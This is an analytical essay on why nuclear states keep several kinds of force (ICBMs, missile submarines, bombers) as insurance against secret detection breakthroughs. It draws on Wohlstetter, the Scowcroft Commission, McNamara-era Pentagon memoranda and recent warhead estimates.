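# Nuclear force diversity as a hedge against unknown detection breakthroughs

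## What must survive for a nuclear state to retaliate?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat's weak point is that an attacker may strike those weapons first. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities or economy. A second strike is retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. A state that cannot carry out a second strike may give a determined attacker little reason to hold back, even if it owns thousands of warheads.

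Partly for this reason, some nuclear powers keep several kinds of force. The United States has kept three since the early 1960s: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and long-range bombers. Each kind is called a "leg", and an arsenal with three legs is a triad, while one with two is a dyad. One argument for keeping all three is that if an opponent finds a way to defeat one leg, the country can still retaliate with the others. How much protection this provides depends on what each leg needs to survive and on who knows about its weaknesses.

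### From surviving the attack to reaching the target

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the American analyst Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on the "capability to strike second", and that the number of weapons a state has before a war is a poor guide to that capability. The common view at the time was that merely owning nuclear weapons was enough. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter supposed that the defender spread those bombers over ten sites and sheltered each so well that only a crater-making hit could destroy it. He still put a bomber's chance of surviving a full attack at about one in a million.

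Wohlstetter broke the ability to retaliate into six hurdles, all of which a force must clear. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents. It must survive the attack. Leaders must then decide to retaliate and get the decision to the crews. The weapons must have the range to reach enemy territory, get past fighters and missile defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. On the last hurdle, Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that about 60 would be needed if the city had good blast shelters.

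To retaliate despite a surprise weakness, a state needs surviving weapons, a surviving means of ordering their use, and a way through to the target. The second is the easiest to forget. RAND's 1959 memorandum *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* held that the control system must survive the attack it is meant to deter, including the places where leaders decide and the network that carries information to and from them. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which Brent Scowcroft led and which advised Ronald Reagan on the future of American ICBMs, ranked command and control as the first defence priority, ahead of any missile or submarine. The legs of the nuclear force also share parts of this system, so a failure there could leave several of them unable to retaliate.

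### What each leg relies on

States have protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them against blast and by concealing them. A review of work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, adds a third method, redundancy, which means owning more weapons than an attacker can destroy. Each leg of a nuclear force relies on a different mix of these methods.

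| Kind of force | What its survival relies on | Typical difficulty after surviving | What a detection breakthrough adds for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs in silos | Hardness, numbers, and warning in time to launch | Missile defences | Little, because the attacker already knows the positions |
| ICBMs on mobile launchers | Staying hidden, helped by movement | Receiving the order while dispersed | A direct threat to survival |
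| Missile submarines | Staying hidden at sea | Receiving the order under water | A direct threat to survival |
| Bombers | Taking off before warheads hit the base | Range and air defences | Little on the ground, possibly a lot in flight |

Silos are large, permanent, and easy to count from orbit. Their owner protects them by hardening them with concrete and steel, by building so many that an attacker must use a large part of its own arsenal on them, and by keeping the option of launch on warning, which means firing the missiles after sensors detect an attack and before its warheads arrive. An attacker needs no new way to find silos, so the threat to them has come mostly from missile accuracy. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces judged in 1983 that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBM force, and it doubted that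 fixed silos would stay reasonably survivable beyond the end of the century.

There is a small exception when a state has more silos than missiles, because an attacker benefits from knowing which silos are empty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the United States keeps 450 silos for 400 deployed ICBMs. An attacker that could identify the empty silos could skip at most 50 of the 450 aim points.

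Missile submarines have far less physical protection than silos, and a navy can afford only a few of them, so their survival depends almost entirely on the attacker not knowing where they are. This has worked well so far. The Atlantic Council's *In defense of the US maintaining a balanced nuclear triad* describes American boats as virtually undetectable at sea. But much of the American nuclear force depends on that concealment. In treaty data from September 2022, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, submarine missiles carried 981 of the 1,420 warheads counted on American strategic forces, or about 69 per cent. The true share was lower because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The submarine warheads were on 14 boats, of which perhaps 12 were operational at a time, and fewer still would have been at sea.

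A detection breakthrough is a new sensor, signature or method of analysis that reveals forces which had been safely hidden. It would remove the main protection of submarines and of the mobile ICBMs that Russia and China field and the United States does not, although a missile truck can carry some armour. After finding a moving target, the attacker would still have to deliver a weapon before the target moved on.

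An attacker knows where the main bomber bases are, and a bomber on the ground is easy to destroy, so the bomber force depends on crews taking off in time. In the 1950s many people believed that a third of the American force was always airborne and ready for combat. Wohlstetter checked the public record and found that the bombers averaged 31 hours of flight a month, about four per cent of the time, and that some of those hours were flown without bombs or full fuel. A new sensor would add little to the threat against parked aircraft, but one that could track stealth aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles would matter later, when the bomber or its weapons try to get through air defences.

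Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better accuracy has undercut hardening and better remote sensing has undercut concealment, so nuclear deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent. If they are right, silos and hidden forces are both becoming more vulnerable, but for different technical reasons. Owning both is useful because of that difference. Better ocean sensing, for example, would help an attacker find submarines but not destroy silos.

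### Known and undiscovered weaknesses

A state can repair a weakness it knows about. In the early 1950s the United States based many of its bombers overseas, close to the Soviet Union, because they lacked the range to operate from home. Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviet Union might have delivered 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on those bases as it could at intercontinental range. The Air Force moved many of the bombers back to the continental United States and kept the overseas bases mainly for refuelling. Wohlstetter still thought the force dangerously exposed in 1958. The Defense Post (2024) concludes that his worry was soon out of date, because the United States deployed Minuteman missiles in silos and Polaris missiles on submarines from 1960 onwards.

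Repairs of this kind are slow, though. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and was due to finish in 2031. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy has since said the boat is late. A government that learned today of a serious flaw in its submarines could fairly quickly change where and how they patrol, but would wait many years for a new design.

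A state cannot repair a weakness it has not found. It can only arrange its forces so that it could bear the loss if an opponent exploited one. Much of the disagreement over the triad is about how likely such a weakness is. The Cato Institute (2013), arguing against the triad, wrote that no adversary could destroy all American missile submarines and that "there would be time to adjust if that changed." This is a reasonable assumption if the change is visible, and an opponent that needed hundreds of new ships or a vast network of seabed sensors would find it hard to hide them. The assumption is weaker if the breakthrough is a better way to analyse data the opponent already collects, because an intelligence service might then have very little to detect.

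Confident judgements in this field have proved wrong before. In 1956 the British physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had worked on military analysis during the war, wrote that it was fairly safe to disregard the possibility of a secret device that would overturn public calculations. A few pages later he dismissed as unlikely a report that American scientists had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. The report was correct, and Wohlstetter pointed out that it invalidated Blackett's calculations. The example shows that a careful analyst can reason well and still be wrong because somebody else is keeping a secret. It does not show that a government misjudged its own forces, since Blackett was an outsider working from public information.

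How dangerous an undiscovered weakness is depends on who else has missed it.

If neither side knows about a flaw, the flawed force deters as well as a sound one, because deterrence depends on what the opponent believes. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces described deterrence as a "set of beliefs in the minds of the Soviet leaders" about American capabilities and will. The flaw could still matter if war began for some other reason, but more often it would go unnoticed until one side discovered it through research. If the force's owner discovers it first, it can fix the flaw quietly, and the opponent may never learn of it.

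The most dangerous case, and the one force diversity is best suited to, is when only the attacker knows about the breakthrough. The owner still rates its force as healthy, so it has no reason to spend money on a repair. The attacker has a strong reason to stay silent, since even a hint might prompt the owner to change its patrols or equipment. That makes the secret hard to use for blackmail and more useful for an attack. Wohlstetter warned against taking comfort here from the general uncertainty of nuclear planning. The defender may be deeply uncertain about what the attacker can do, but the attacker does not share that particular uncertainty and can also choose when to strike.

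Once both sides know about a weakness, its owner can start to fix it, but the danger remains for a time. The attacker can see that its advantage will not last, and the owner may be tempted to put its forces on a faster trigger until the weakness is fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the risks of competition in AI, describes how nuclear powers move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously as it becomes more feasible to destroy their weapons in a preventive strike. A weakness known to both sides can therefore raise the risk of war by mistake, even if neither wants to exploit it.

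### Three kinds of hedge

Here, a hedge is a capability that a state keeps in case another fails in a way it cannot now foresee. Unlike a repair, it does not require the state to know the cause of the failure. The state does not have to guess whether a new sensor, a spy or a mechanical fault will make its submarines vulnerable, as long as it has another capability that would still work afterwards. Nuclear states have three main ways to arrange this, and they do not all help in the same circumstances.

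The most familiar hedge is another leg of the nuclear force. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces wrote that having several strategic forces lets each one serve as a hedge against Soviet success in endangering the others. It considered the vulnerability of American silos a real concern at the time, but one that would have been far more serious without submarines at sea and a bomber force. It also warned against relying so heavily on submarines that nothing could offset a Soviet breakthrough in anti-submarine warfare. Another leg is already in place when a breakthrough is revealed, so it can help even if the attacker has kept the breakthrough completely secret. It can also complicate the timing of an attack. The drawback is that the state must build, crew and modernise a whole second or third force, possibly for a failure that never happens.

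A state can also add protection within a leg. It can harden silos, disperse bombers, make missiles mobile, or build more shelters than it has missiles so that an attacker doesn't know which ones are occupied. Decoys, which are objects or activities made to look like real weapons, also make it harder for an attacker to identify the real targets. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces favoured spreading the value of a leg over more targets. It recommended a small ICBM with a single warhead, so that one attacking warhead could never destroy more than one. It also recommended research on smaller missile submarines, because a few large boats with around 200 warheads each would be very attractive targets.

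Dispersal alone was a losing competition for the defender, because bombers cost far more than the missiles needed to destroy them. Wohlstetter calculated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile able to destroy it on the ground cost perhaps 16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would lose about ten times what the attacker spent. Protection within a leg also has a more basic limit, because the improved weapons usually still depend on the same kind of protection as before. Twenty small submarines are harder to hunt than ten large ones, but all twenty depend on concealment. Making them quieter would not help much against a sensor that detected something other than sound.

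The remaining kind is weapons in reserve. Some are deployed weapons that leaders hold back from the first exchange, a role that suits submarines because they can stay hidden for months. Others are stored warheads that crews could load onto missiles and bombers if part of the force failed. The American nuclear review of 2001 called these stored warheads the "responsive force", which was expected to enter service over weeks, months and years, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that about half of the 400 deployed American ICBMs, which now carry one warhead each, could carry three, adding roughly 400 warheads. Putting missiles back into the 50 empty silos would probably take several years.

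Given these timescales, stored warheads mainly help a state that learns of a weakness in peacetime, because loading existing warheads is much faster than building a new submarine. If an attacker keeps its discovery secret until the day it attacks, the state has only what it has already deployed. Stored warheads would add to a second strike only if they survived along with missiles or aircraft to carry them.

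## How are different nuclear forces supposed to protect one another?

The fullest official case for keeping several kinds of nuclear force is in the April 1983 report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, which was written to settle a dispute over the MX, a new ICBM with ten warheads. In December 1982 the House of Representatives had voted 245 to 176 against paying to produce the missile, after the administration's plan for protecting it on the ground was widely ridiculed. Ronald Reagan then appointed the commission, which recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing silos. It therefore had to explain why missiles that the Soviet Union could probably destroy were still worth buying, and it argued that each leg of the triad should be assessed together with the others.

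The Scowcroft Commission conceded that the triad was partly an accident of history, but argued that its legs insure one another, that they divide an opponent's research effort, and that an attack on one leg gets in the way of an attack on another. It also valued each leg's special traits, such as the accuracy of ICBMs, but those concern what the weapons can do once they have survived. Miller (1983), in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, wrote that the findings seemed to be "a recipe for acquiring the MX, nothing more." That possible motive is a reason to check the commission's reasoning closely, but most of it applies to any ICBM.

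### Insurance against a breakthrough at sea

According to the commission, the legs of the nuclear force had compensated for one another before, when confidence in silo-based ICBMs eased worries about the bombers. The commission wanted ICBMs to do the same for submarines if the Soviet Union ever learned to find them.

However, the ICBMs would have to survive too. *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (Cavaiola and Dombey, 1983), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, cited predictions that up to 95 per cent of Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBM, would soon be vulnerable to a first strike. The 1,000 Minutemen carried about 2,100 warheads. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of the missiles before the United States launched any, roughly 100 warheads would remain. Those could destroy many cities, but they would replace only a small fraction of the submarine force's roughly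 5,000 warheads.

The commission knew that many people wanted any new ICBM to be almost totally survivable by itself for this reason. It did not insist on that, because it held that a leg can contribute a great deal even if its survival depends on another leg. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* criticized this position from the hawkish side, arguing that survivable ICBMs were the foundation of deterrence and that even the early 1990s would be too late to get them. The commission could reply that the silos get their extra protection from the bombers, so a breakthrough against submarines would leave that protection intact. The value of the hedge then depends on how much protection bombers actually give the silos.

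Other critics thought the danger was too remote to justify paying for protection against it. Miller pointed out that the commission weakened its own case by predicting that submarines would stay highly survivable for a long time. He also pointed out that the existing ICBMs could serve as the hedge without the MX. This second point seems stronger to me than the first alone, since a low probability is a reason to spend less on a hedge, but not necessarily to spend nothing.

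Ten years later, Chelimsky (1993), in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, told the Senate that a long, classified study by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found claims about coming Soviet breakthroughs in submarine detection to be unsubstantiated. Operational tests showed that submerged American boats were even harder to detect than most people believed, and the auditors saw no current or long-term technology that would change this. Yet officials had often used the projected threat to justify costly upgrades to the other legs of the triad.

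A weakness of the insurance argument is that it needs no evidence of a particular threat, so it can be used to support almost any amount of spending. The auditors preferred to compare the cost of each warhead that would arrive on target, and by that measure the B-2 bomber cost between two and a half and five times as much as the newest submarine missile. But that comparison assumed the submarines would survive, and the insurance is meant to cover the possibility that they don't. A government can't use either method to work out how much to spend on a second or third leg.

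### Dividing the opponent's research

The commission also argued that a triad changes what an opponent chooses to work on. If the Soviet Union could concentrate on countering one or two kinds of force, it said, both the incentive to do so and the potential gains would rise sharply. The argument is both that spreading research over several problems makes each less likely to be solved, and that solving only one is worth less while the other forces still work.

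Warhead counts give a rough idea of the second effect. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2024*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024) estimated that the United States had about 970 warheads on submarine missiles, 400 on ICBMs and 300 at bomber bases at home. An opponent that could neutralise every submarine would remove 58 per cent of that total and still face 700 warheads. If the United States gave up its ICBMs and changed nothing else, the same breakthrough would remove 76 per cent, and the remaining 300 warheads would be at a few known bases. An opponent would therefore gain much more from finding a way to neutralise the submarines.

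It is harder to show that the triad slowed Soviet research. According to the commission, the Soviet Union had built ICBMs that could threaten silos, had a dense national air defence network, and was giving high priority to anti-submarine warfare, so it was working against all three legs at once. Chelimsky later judged that American officials had overstated the resulting danger to each leg, and that the air defences the B-2 was meant to defeat never appeared. Divided Soviet effort could explain these findings, but so could the difficulty of finding submarines, however much an opponent spends.

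The argument assumes that progress against one leg helps little against the others. This was fairly reasonable in 1983, when threatening silos depended mainly on missile guidance and threatening submarines mainly on sonar and ships. The argument also assumes that research effort is scarce enough that the opponent must choose which leg to work against.

### Why attacks on bombers and silos interfere

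The commission's most original argument is about timing. A Soviet ICBM needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the American coast needed less than half that, but submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to seriously threaten hardened silos. An attacker would therefore use submarine missiles against bomber bases and ICBMs against silos, and would have to choose between launching them at the same time and having them land at the same time.

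The table shows both choices, using the commission's account and the reaction time Cavaiola and Dombey assumed for bomber crews on peacetime alert.

| Minutes after first launch | Warheads land together | Missiles leave together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ICBMs leave; submarines wait | ICBMs and submarine missiles leave |
| About 7 | First alert bombers take off | First alert bombers take off |
| Just under 15 | Submarines still have not fired | Warheads hit bomber bases |
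| 15 to 30 | Submarines fire; alert bombers are far away | Silos are intact and can still launch |
| About 30 | Warheads hit bases and silos | Warheads hit silos, which may be empty |

If the attacker times its warheads to land together, its ICBM launch gives the alert bombers time to escape. If it launches its missiles together, it may catch more bombers on or near their bases, but more than 15 minutes then pass before any warheads hit the silos. The commission wrote that Soviet leaders should have no confidence that the United States would hold back its ICBMs in that time.

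The commission called this "launch after attack" to separate it from two more controversial options. Launch on warning relies on sensors alone, which can be wrong. Launch under attack is a looser term that usually means firing while an attack is in progress. In the commission's example, large nuclear explosions have already happened on American soil, so a president would not risk starting a war over a false alarm. The launch therefore counts as a second strike, even though the missiles have not yet been attacked.

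A president would still have about 15 minutes to decide, though in terrible conditions. Cavaiola and Dombey assumed that the Soviet Union might aim some of its submarine missiles at command and communications sites, so the explosions that proved the attack was real might also cut off the people who had to respond. One American backup is the E-6B, a Navy aircraft that relays orders to submarines and can also control the launch of ICBMs from the air, according to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s*. In any case, the commission's argument required only that an attacker could not count on the United States failing to respond.

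### How many bombers would escape?

Cavaiola and Dombey modelled a Soviet attack in which the missiles are launched at the same time. About 30 per cent of American bombers stood on alert in peacetime, and they assumed the attack would destroy the rest. With the force of 1983, 94 per cent of the alert bombers escaped, or about 28 per cent of the whole fleet. If Soviet submarine missiles flew a lower and faster path, which the Soviet Union had not yet shown it could do, 65 per cent of the alert bombers escaped. In the worst case, which combined fast missiles, submarines closer to the coast and slow bomber crews, 16 per cent escaped, although nearly the whole fleet was on alert.

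These results complicate the commission's conclusion that bombers and ICBMs are safer together than either would be alone. If 94 per cent of alert bombers escape even when the attacker launches everything at once, the attacker loses very little by delaying its submarine missiles so that all the missiles land together. The quarter-hour gap then disappears, and the bombers give the silos no extra protection. The attacker faces a dilemma only when prompt submarine missiles could catch a large share of the bombers. Cavaiola and Dombey warned that their figures were better for comparing cases than for predicting an outcome, so I would not rely on the exact percentages. But the commission's conclusion is more convincing when the bombers are in some danger than when they are very safe.

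### Which assumptions still hold in 2026?

The assumption that bombers would be on alert has become the least accurate. The United States took its bombers off routine nuclear alert in 1991. In 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States recommended planning to keep part of the future fleet on continuous alert, which implies that none of it was on such alert at the time. Fewer bombers are also available for the role. The Bulgarian news report *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52* (Dir.bg, February 2026) put 30 of the 76 B-52s in a conventional-only configuration. The Air Force said it could restore their nuclear role, but nobody had decided to do so. In September the service began a campaign to get more B-52s and B-1s fit to fly by speeding up parts and maintenance (Stassis, *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign*, 2026).

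In a surprise attack, the attacker no longer has to choose between catching bombers and catching missiles. It can time all its warheads to land together and expect to find the bombers parked. The attacker faces that choice again if a crisis gives the Air Force time to arm its bombers and put crews on alert.

The assumption about submarine missiles has weakened too. The commission expected them to threaten hardened targets in the 1990s, and Chelimsky found that the American Trident II was already about as effective against such targets as the MX. An opponent with a comparable missile could attack silos and bomber bases from close range at the same time. But at two or three warheads per silo, a common planning figure, attacking 400 silos would take 800 to 1,200 warheads. Moving enough submarines towards the American coast to deliver them would probably warn the United States of an attack.

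ICBMs take about half an hour to fly between continents, and the United States still keeps its own ready to launch. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* argues that this readiness complicates an attack even if no president ever uses it. An attacker cannot know whether its warheads will hit empty silos, so it has to commit several to each target at the start. If the missiles were off alert, the attacker could strike once, check the damage by satellite and fire again only at the survivors. The effect depends on working warning systems and leaders who trust them.

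### What would be left without ICBMs?

In *Rethinking the US strategic triad* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023), Cimbala and Korb considered whether the United States could manage with submarines and bombers alone. They noted that silos are so exposed that the country already operates something like a dyad unless it launches its ICBMs on warning. Defenders of ICBMs reply that without the silos, Russia would need only tens of warheads to disable the remaining bomber bases, submarine ports and command sites. Cimbala and Korb accepted that figure only for an attack out of the blue, which they thought very unlikely. They assumed that a political crisis would come first and both sides' forces would already be on alert, and judged that submarines and bombers could then still inflict unacceptable damage.

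They did not count surviving warheads, but the next table gives a rough count. It combines the 2024 estimates by Kristensen and colleagues with survival rates from Cavaiola and Dombey, who assumed that about 74 per cent of available Trident submarines were at sea in peacetime and nearly all of them in a crisis. For bombers in a crisis, the table uses the study's figures of 95 per cent on alert and 85 per cent of those escaping. The rates are over 40 years old. The rows with a detection breakthrough assume the extreme case in which the attacker destroys every submarine.

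| Type of attack | Submarine warheads left | Bomber warheads left | Total without ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, submarines hidden | About 720 | 0 | About 720 |
| After a crisis, submarines hidden | About 970 | About 240 | About 1,210 |
| After a crisis, submarines found | 0 | About 240 | About 240 |
| Surprise, submarines found | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cimbala and Korb look right as long as submarines stay hidden, even for the surprise attack that they set aside. The case for ICBMs depends on the last two rows. The Congressional Research Service (1981) took a similar view, writing that two systems could suffice in theory if both were superlative at surviving and at getting through defences. Bombers that spend peacetime parked do not meet that standard.

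Cimbala and Korb discussed putting ICBMs in deep tunnels, where the missiles could offset any breakthrough in anti-submarine warfare without having to be launched on warning. They also suggested a smaller force of 300 ICBMs, half of them mobile. In *Approaches to Deterrence*, Cimbala and Lowther called ICBMs a "vital and affordable leg of the triad."

In the last two rows, today's silo-based missiles would help mainly if they were launched before the attacking warheads arrived, which could add as many as 400 warheads. If the United States waited and lost 95 per cent of its ICBMs, the share that worried planners in 1983, it would have about 20 left. If an opponent that had also found the submarines attacked by surprise, almost all American retaliation would depend on a president deciding to launch within half an hour, probably based on sensor data alone.

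## Was the American triad built as insurance against surprise?

Pentagon planners were defending a mix of nuclear forces as insurance against surprise in 1960 and 1961, about a decade before the word "triad" came into use, and this argument affected which weapons they bought and which they refused. The Scowcroft Commission defended the triad in 1983, more than 20 years after the United States began to deploy it. Several later writers argue that rivalry between the armed services produced the three legs and that the justification came afterwards. They are mostly right about how the legs began, but the planners' early use of the insurance argument counts against their second claim.

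### Three programmes with separate origins

Bombers came first because the United States had wartime experience of building them and could use allied airfields close to the Soviet Union. The historian Wellerstein (2016) recounts in *A brief history of the nuclear triad* that bomber pilots ran the Air Force and had little interest in long-range missiles. In 1949 the National Security Council gave ballistic missiles no research priority. The hydrogen bomb changed this, because a missile with a megaton warhead could miss by a long way and still destroy its target. Atlas, the first American ICBM, became a full-scale programme in 1954.

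The Navy's main worry was being left out. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration limited funding to four large missile programmes, none of which belonged to the Navy, so the Navy joined the Army's Jupiter project. Jupiter's liquid fuel was dangerous on a submarine. Naval officers wanted a smaller solid-fuel missile, and they persuaded the Army to treat their design as a "back-up" so that it would not look like a new programme. Describing the missile as a hedge helped the Navy get a project it already wanted, and the work led to Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile.

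The Air Force did hedge in these years by developing a second ICBM, Titan, in case Atlas failed. According to Wellerstein, the government had six missile programmes and meant to keep the best two, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower felt he had to deploy them all. Titan was insurance against an engineering failure, but it would not have helped much if an opponent had found a way to defeat ICBMs in general.

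Money explains much of the Navy's interest in Polaris. *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), the Cato Institute's case for a submarine-only force, reports that the Air Force's share of the military budget grew from 33 to 45 per cent between 1954 and 1960, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell from 65 to 51 per cent. Polaris gave the Navy a role in the main mission again. One senior admiral, Ruthven Libby, wrote privately that missiles at sea should largely replace the bombers. His superior, Arleigh Burke, did not want to be seen taking over the Air Force's job and said that other retaliatory systems were essential. So the Navy never pressed the government to choose between the legs of the triad.

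Watson (2017) concludes in *Rethinking the US Nuclear Triad* that the triad "was never planned." Friedman and colleagues write that Air Force leaders began using the word "triad" only in the early 1970s, apparently to explain why the country still needed a manned bomber. Wellerstein found that the word appears in books mainly from that decade onwards.

The age of the word "triad" is weak evidence about the age of the reasoning. Watson wants to drop the bombers, and Friedman and colleagues want to drop the ICBMs as well, so they have some reason to play down the triad's logic. Wellerstein takes no side on how many legs to keep and tells much the same story, which makes that account more credible. But rivalry explains why each leg exists better than it explains the size of the force. In 1961 the Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in silos and 300 on mobile launchers by 1967. In his 1967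 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the force at 1,000 launchers, all of them underground.

### Insurance in the papers of 1960 and 1961

In December 1960 a Pentagon analysis group finished a comparison of strategic weapons that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had requested. Its summary reached the White House with Chapla (1961), *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31*. The analysts recommended a mix of the planned forces, partly because the best choice depended on things they could not know. The more missiles the Soviet Union had for attacking American forces, the better mobile missiles and Polaris looked compared with missiles in silos. The analysts described a longer-range version of Polaris as insurance against effective Soviet anti-submarine forces. They also wrote that aircraft could still threaten retaliation if missile defences began to work.

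This is the insurance argument in nearly its modern form. But the group was choosing among weapons that the services had already started, so its report does not show that anyone began the programmes for this reason. The group also found that once the United States had an effective basic force, which system it added next made little difference.

McNamara took the reasoning further in a September 1961 paper on which weapons to buy, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. His staff assumed a well-planned Soviet attack on American forces at normal peacetime alert. They then estimated the retaliation using optimistic, median and pessimistic figures for how many weapons would survive, work properly and get through Soviet defences. The pessimistic case was meant to answer the question "What happens if everything goes badly?"

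The table gives the results for the forces planned for mid-1965. The damage figures are for industrial floor space in the 170 largest Soviet cities.

| Assumptions | Weapons on target, McNamara's force | Weapons on target, services' force | Floor space destroyed, either force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2,482 | 2,993 | 88% |
| Median | 1,107 | 1,487 | 80% |
| Pessimistic | 399 | 691 | 69% |

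In the pessimistic case, McNamara's force delivered 84 per cent fewer weapons than in the optimistic one but still destroyed more than two thirds of the floor space. The services' plans would have cost about $10 billion more over five years and done no more damage to the cities, though they did better against some military targets. McNamara therefore used pessimistic planning partly to show that he already had enough weapons.

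In the test, every part of the force did badly at once, but only within ranges that the staff thought reasonable. McNamara wrote that uncertainties about the American forces were "not unbounded" and that results outside the range were unlikely. A secret discovery that exposed every submarine would have been outside the range tested.

McNamara dealt with that danger separately, by asking for 50 Minuteman missiles on mobile launchers. They would be a hedge if the Soviet Union built far more ICBMs than expected, if its missiles were more accurate, if American silos turned out to be weaker than their designers thought, or if "unexpected advances" in anti-submarine warfare made Polaris less secure. Buying them would cost $935 million, about twice as much as buying 100 missiles in silos. McNamara listed problems the mobile missiles might have, such as fallout, sabotage and the difficulty of moving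 explosives around the country.

McNamara wanted to start production early to shorten the wait if the country turned out to need the missiles, and he planned to cancel them if it did not. The Kennedy administration did cancel them, giving up the one weapon in the paper that McNamara justified as protection against a breakthrough at sea. The United States kept bombers and silo missiles that it had bought largely for other reasons.

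### Planning for a greater-than-expected threat

By 1963 the Pentagon was judging its forces by "assured destruction", the ability to devastate the Soviet Union after a surprise attack and under pessimistic assumptions. How pessimistic those assumptions should be was disputed. *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963) argued that fewer Minuteman missiles than the Pentagon wanted would meet the standard.

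McNamara's staff then began to design threats worse than the intelligence agencies expected. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* describes the 1966 version. In it, the Soviet Union would put six accurate three-megaton warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles and have 150 of these missiles ready by the 1973 budget year, giving it 900 warheads to use against about 1,000 American silos. It would also build a national missile defence with more than 4,000 interceptors. The warheads would destroy many American missiles on the ground, and the interceptors would stop some of those that survived.

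McNamara wrote that the United States had no evidence of Soviet work on multiple warheads, but might not see any until about three years before the warheads were deployed in significant numbers. He estimated that the two improvements would cost the Soviet Union about $30 billion over five years, roughly 40 per cent more than it was already spending on strategic forces. He considered this threat unlikely but possible, and worth preparing for.

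The preparation included real purchases. McNamara recommended converting 31 Polaris submarines to carry Poseidon, a missile with several warheads that could each hit a different target. He called it insurance against the larger threat, but he also preferred it because it did more for each dollar. He also asked for equipment to help Minuteman warheads get past missile defences. His staff priced several further hedges, including ten new Poseidon submarines, interceptors to protect Minuteman silos, and missile ships built to look like merchant vessels, but he wrote that the country did not yet need to commit to any of them.

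The memorandum lists the ten-year cost, in millions of dollars, of each thousand pounds of payload. These figures show why a planner might want two different forces even without a theory of the triad.

| Missile | In the inventory | Working after a light attack | Working after a heavy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II | 4.5 | 6.9 | 62.0 |
| Polaris A-3 | 14.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

Per surviving missile, Minuteman cost less than a quarter as much as Polaris after a light attack but almost twice as much after a heavy one, because so few of the missiles in silos survived. If a government does not know which attack it will face, owning some of each missile limits how badly it can go wrong.

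These figures assumed that Soviet missiles could not hurt the submarines at sea. A Soviet breakthrough in finding submarines would have raised the price of surviving Polaris payload in the same way. Elsewhere in the memorandum, McNamara mentioned an unexpectedly serious anti-submarine threat as a possible reason to spread the missiles over more boats, but the extra boats would all still have depended on concealment.

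The Pentagon later added a test that comes closer to the modern argument for the triad. By the late 1960s, its analysts were testing the planned force against the high end of the intelligence estimates for every part of the Soviet arsenal. They then removed major components of the American force to check that the country could still retaliate after an unforeseen technological breakthrough. After that, they tried a Soviet threat designed specifically to defeat the deterrent. They also worked out how long each countermeasure would take to develop, so that the government could begin early enough. A companion set of tables covered 14 scenarios in each of the next ten years, and most of the scenarios assumed that a large part of the force had an undiscovered weakness.

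This is good evidence that officials took the danger seriously before they needed a slogan for it, but weaker evidence that the danger determined what they built. Friedman and colleagues point out that in his 1963 budget paper, McNamara calculated the explosive power needed for assured destruction and made that total the cap for each leg, without explaining the implied judgement that only one leg might survive. The result fitted the forces he already planned to buy. They add that the war plans still aimed most weapons at Soviet forces, in keeping with the older idea of striking first to protect Europe. The memoranda show how McNamara defended his budget, but they may not show how he arrived at it.

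### STRAT-X and the decision to wait

The Pentagon also commissioned STRAT-X, a 1966–67 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, to find missile systems that could still retaliate if Soviet missiles and missile defences improved greatly in the 1970s. The analysts compared more than 100 ways of basing missiles on land and at sea. One option they rated well was a submarine whose much longer-range missiles would let it hide in far more of the ocean and still reach its targets. This option, the Undersea Long-range Missile System, eventually became Trident.

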